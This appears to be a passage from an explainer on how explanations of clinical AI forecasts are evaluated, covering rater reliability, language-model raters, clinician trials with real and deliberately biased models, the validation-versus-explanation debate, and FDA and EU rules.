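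Expert knowledge can also correct a misleading metric. If one explanation lists respiratory rate and another lists oxygen flow, an overlap score treats them as disagreeing completely. But Brankovic and colleagues point out that both inputs indicate a breathing problem, so a clinician may respond to both explanations in the same way. For this reason, the researchers' clinical adviser had them drop one standard measure of ranking agreement.

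Raters may favor explanations that match what they already believe. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a study of 112 clinicians and developers in which clinicians relied on established medical knowledge while developers looked for new patterns. If a model had found a real but unfamiliar warning sign, clinicians might well give a low rating to the explanation that revealed it. Writing the lists beforehand exposes this bias but doesn't remove it. It is better to treat an expert's objection as a reason to investigate. If a doctor finds the attribution to asthma strange, a developer can test the model and look at how the hospital treated patients with asthma, instead of choosing a different explanation method.

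Disagreement between raters is partly a problem of numbers. If the ratings of any two clinicians have a correlation of $r$, the reliability of the average of $k$ clinicians is

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With a correlation of $r=0.3$, which is within the range for the 30 pattern names, four raters give a reliability of 0.63 and ten give 0.81. With a correlation of 0.04, ten raters would reach only 0.29. When the correlation is that low, the question probably needs changing. "Does this name claim more than these measurements show?" is easier to answer consistently than "Which text has better clinical concepts?"

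Clinicians can't see inside the model, and adding more raters doesn't change that. Jacovi and Goldberg excluded human judgement from tests of faithfulness for a similar reason. Clinicians can still help if they can change the inputs and rerun the forecast. A diabetes specialist might think to try a dose of insulin shortly before exercise, a combination that a developer could easily overlook. The result then depends on the model's forecast rather than on how convincing the explanation looks.

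### Language models as substitute raters

A language model can judge thousands of explanations cheaply, which would make large reviews with many false explanations practical. In the sparse-autoencoder study, GPT-4o's overall preferences were in the same direction as the clinicians' on clinical concepts and next steps. Someone who only wanted to know which style of text clinicians tend to prefer might have got the right answer from GPT-4o.

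GPT-4o was no guide to individual cases, since its agreement with the clinicians was close to chance. The clinicians agreed with each other almost as poorly, so GPT-4o arguably did about as well as a fifth clinician, though matching raters who don't agree is a very low standard. A fair test would use questions that clinicians answer consistently and check whether the language model catches the same planted errors as they do.

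GPT-4o is also old by now, and newer models may judge medical content much better. Their ratings would still not be evidence of faithfulness, because a language model that reads only the explanation and the patient's data, like a doctor, cannot see how the forecasting model used that data. It also learned what a good explanation looks like largely from human writing. A language model would be more useful if it had access to the forecasting model and ran ablation and direction tests on it. Its conclusions would then rest on how the forecasts changed, and other researchers could repeat the tests.

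## Do explanations improve clinical decisions?

A clinician can find an explanation clear and sensible but still make the same decision they would have made without it. So researchers have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without explanations to find out whether the explanations are useful.

Explanations improved decisions in some of these experiments, but in most they made no measurable difference or did harm. There is little evidence that explanations help clinicians notice when a model is wrong. Even a clear improvement in decisions wouldn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a false explanation can also persuade a doctor to follow a good model.

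### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and a computed score stands in for quality. Ablation agreement and stability belong here.
- Human-grounded: people, often without medical training, do a simplified task, such as using an explanation to predict the model's output.
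- Application-grounded: real users do the real task or part of it, such as doctors choosing a dose.

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence of usefulness because they test the system on its intended task, but they are the most expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim think computed scores are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them. By that standard, a high ablation score is weak evidence of clinical value until someone shows that explanations with higher scores lead to better decisions.

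Lay people are cheaper to recruit than doctors but may react differently to explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations made lay participants more likely to defer to the AI, while experienced physicians were less likely to follow its mistaken advice.

### Persuasion and error detection

*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) recommends holding the predictions constant, varying only the explanation, and measuring error detection, how often clinicians rightly accept or reject advice, time and workload.

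Accuracy alone can be misleading. Take a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer. Let $a$ be the share of the model's advice that is right, $r$ the share of right advice that clinicians accept, and $w$ the share of wrong advice they accept. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,r+(1-a)(1-w)$$

Suppose an explanation makes clinicians 15 percentage points more likely to accept any advice, right or wrong:

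| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 65% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right 80% of the time | 66% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if the model is right 40% of the time | 58% | 55% |

With the better model, the explanation raises accuracy by 9 points, although clinicians now follow 13 wrong recommendations per hundred patients instead of 10. With the worse model, the same explanation lowers accuracy. In general, if an explanation raises both acceptance rates, $r$ and $w$, by $\Delta$, accuracy changes by $(2a-1)\Delta$. Such an explanation only persuades clinicians to accept more recommendations. To help them detect errors, it would have to widen the gap between $r$ and $w$.

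*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, found that explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, a result that was only just significant. The explanations may have worked by persuasion, because their effect on how often participants followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that they helped people tell the two apart.

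Counting how often doctors accept or reject advice can also miss how they use it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The experiment varied the form of the advice, not the explanation.

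An expert panel rated 56.3% of decisions optimal when physicians saw a single recommended treatment and 47.1% when they were unaided, but the difference was not significant. Always following the recommendation would have been optimal in only 31.8% of decisions. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these choices were far more likely to be optimal than choices further away. Counting these close choices as rejections would have hidden how the advice helped.

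### A biased model and its heat maps

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested directly whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model, in a randomised experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. The clinicians saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one, and a randomly chosen group also saw heat maps of what had influenced each prediction. These are the changes in diagnostic accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI:

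| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A summary of the trial, Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), says the explanations did not mitigate the harm. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point drop with explanations in a discussion of how they can be counterproductive, but the biased model did at least as much harm without them.

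The heat maps showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who understood this would have had good reason to distrust the model. But a heat map only marks a place on the X-ray, so the clinician has to work out that highlighted bone means the model is responding to age. A written warning might have worked better. Forecasts from hospital records may also be easier to question, since their explanations name the inputs.

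### Doses for patients with sepsis

Two experiments on sepsis are closer to intensive care forecasting. In the first, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the most important inputs.

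Compared with no advice, the AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one. The vasopressor dose shifted by the same amount in both cases. Doctors took about 80 seconds per patient with or without an explanation, and their ratings of the explanations' usefulness did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

There is no agreed correct dose for treating sepsis, so this experiment measured influence on doctors' decisions rather than the quality of those decisions. The average shift could have stayed the same even if the explanations had made doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less.

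The second experiment used advice that was clearly safe or unsafe. For *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) built a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients and received two unsafe recommendations, which were extreme over- or underdoses. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. When requests for a senior opinion are counted too, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92%.

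All the recommendations came with four kinds of explanation, so the study had no comparison group to show whether the explanations helped. The doses were also extreme enough that a doctor might have rejected them without reading the explanations.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports eye-tracking data from 19 of these doctors. Their eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, which the researchers describe as no appreciable difference. But that is a 25% rise, compared with 37% for the whole screen, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference reliably. The study is therefore not good evidence that doctors used the explanations to catch unsafe advice, or that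 they ignored them.

### Insulin doses with shuffled explanations

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested explanations of a model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases three times: alone, with the model's dose, and with both the dose and an explanation. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each case.

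| | No AI | Model's dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from 1.14 to 0.89 was statistically significant, but the part that came from adding the explanation was not. The clinicians also saw the same cases under each condition, with the conditions in the same order and at least a week apart, so some of the improvement could be due to practice. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the less experienced clinicians. The more experienced ones became more confident, but their accuracy changed little.

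He and colleagues then tested false explanations, which few studies do. In ten cases, they randomly reassigned the contributions among the inputs and had experts check that the result made no medical sense. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. However, the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so a clinician who sensibly became less confident after reading a nonsensical explanation could score worse. The result suggests that clinicians respond to the content of an explanation, but it doesn't show that they can recognise a false but plausible one.

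### Results across many studies

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations were more likely to reduce performance when the AI was wrong. Most of the 45 studies were about diagnosis, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

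Counting studies this way gives large and small ones equal weight, and "no difference" can mean that a study was too small to detect one. Even when an explanation helps, it may add little to the benefit of the prediction itself. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps.

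Some results are more encouraging. Hatherley and colleagues point out that in the lung lesion experiment where heat maps made radiologists more accurate, the radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. An explanation must have this effect to help people detect errors.

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, had eight sleep professionals mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings. When the professionals used the AI to check their finished work, showing them how it worked improved their median performance by about 30% compared with black-box assistance, but checking this way took longer. The display combined attributions with the AI's confidence and its decision threshold, so the attributions may not have caused the improvement. The researchers also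 judged the results against the standard used to train the AI, which favours professionals who agree with the AI.

There is less evidence on forecasts of death or deterioration. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues found that mortality forecasts made clinicians' own prognoses more accurate but did not change key decisions, such as whether to refer a patient to palliative care. The forecasts came without explanations, which the researchers plan to add in later work.

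An explanation might matter more for a forecast than for a diagnosis because it could suggest what to do next. Wang and colleagues observe that a doctor can't tell what to change from a predicted 78% chance of low blood pressure after the start of anaesthesia, but could reconsider the dose of the anaesthetic propofol if the explanation attributes the risk to it. They add that researchers still need to test whether acting on such explanations helps patients.

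### Why usefulness doesn't settle quality

A false explanation can improve decisions if the model is good. By the formula above, if a model is right 90% of the time and a reassuring text makes clinicians 15 percentage points more likely to accept its advice, accuracy rises by 12 points, even if the text is the same for every patient. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which placebo explanations, which contained no information about the recommendation, produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. Trials of explanations therefore need to compare real explanations with placebos, just as drug trials compare drugs with placebos.

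The insulin study shows how a developer could make explanations more useful but less faithful to the model. He et al. penalised attributions that contradicted medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's lunchtime insulin had been halved and glucose after lunch had risen. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the recommended dose, which is medically backwards. According to the corrected explanation, it raised the dose.

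The correction changed the explanation but not the model. If the model did lower the dose for that reason, the original explanation was faithful and the corrected one hides a dangerous fault. Experts rated the corrected explanations as more medically accurate, and clinicians may well have made better decisions with them, but neither result shows which version correctly described the model.

True explanations can also fail to help. Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps showed a real fault, but clinicians did not act on it. A true explanation can even lead to a worse decision if a clinician mistakes it for medical advice. For example, Model B's attribution of +60 to insulin is faithful, but a clinician who sees it might give less insulin to try to lower the patient's glucose.

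*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study in which 63 surgeons and physicians accepted and trusted explanations designed for clinicians more than raw SHAP plots. Faithful attributions could therefore fail a test of usefulness because they are shown in a confusing chart.

A better experiment would give clinicians the same forecasts with no explanation, with a faithful explanation, or with an equally plausible explanation unrelated to the model, and report results separately for correct and incorrect forecasts. If clinicians caught more errors with the faithful explanation than with the unrelated one, that would be good evidence that the information about the model had helped. The shuffled explanations used by He and colleagues can't provide this evidence because they were implausible as well as false.

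### Should validated outcomes replace explanations?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They consider rigorous validation, both where a model was developed and elsewhere, a more direct way to achieve these goals, and they caution against requiring explanations. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply to each step of this argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

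The argument starts from the claim that a doctor can't tell whether an explanation is right for a particular patient and has to rely on intuition. Cinà and colleagues think this applies mostly to images. If a heat map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model recognised the kidney or something else in the same place. Hospital records contain inputs with clear meanings, such as glucose, so a doctor can judge whether the reasons make sense. Clear meanings make an explanation easier to read, but they don't show how the model used the inputs. The attributions can still be misleading, like the −10 for age in the blood pressure example.

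Cinà and colleagues argue that claiming validation works better than explanations presents a false choice, since a hospital can have both. They add that clinical trials are slow and expensive and often study unrepresentative patients, so developers could use explanations to discard implausible models before a trial. Trials can also leave the cause of an improvement unclear. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* notes that for one well-studied early warning system, nobody has separated the effect of the software from the effect of changes in care made at the same time.

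The pneumonia model is the strongest argument for checking explanations before a trial. Validation at the same hospitals would have confirmed the link between asthma and survival. Researchers found the danger safely by reading a related model, whereas a trial that used the forecasts to send patients home might have revealed it only by harming patients.

More careful validation can also reveal a model's faults without explanations. The sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues studied did better overall than the original clinicians by a standard retrospective measure. When they analysed complex cases separately, the model's advantage was significantly smaller under two of their four definitions of complexity, and it may have done worse than the clinicians.

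The last step compares AI with drugs. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody fully understands, and *“Just” accuracy?* summarises his conclusion that accuracy supported by evidence matters most in medical AI. Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine demands different levels of understanding for different tools. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because someone has to control the ways they can fail. Cinà and colleagues also regard ignorance of how a drug works as a problem to solve, rather than a precedent for AI.

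Models also differ from drugs because their inputs depend on local habits, such as which patients doctors choose to test for lactate, while a drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital. Evidence about a model from one hospital may therefore not apply at another, which is at least as good a reason to repeat the validation as to ask for an explanation.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Cinà and colleagues accept that explanations can't replace validation, and Ghassemi and colleagues object to requiring explanations, which still leaves developers free to use them. Current evidence supports requiring validation much more strongly than requiring explanations. Explanations are easier to justify during development, when someone has time to test a suspicious attribution, than at the bedside.

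### What regulators ask for

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In its guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the program's logic, the data behind it and the validation results. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a glucose forecaster in a patient's phone app wouldn't qualify.

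The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must also describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* interprets the Act as requiring every AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning, but the Act's wording does not go that far. The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

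Neither the FDA guidance nor the Act's transparency rules set a minimum quality standard for explanations or specify how to test whether an explanation matches the model.
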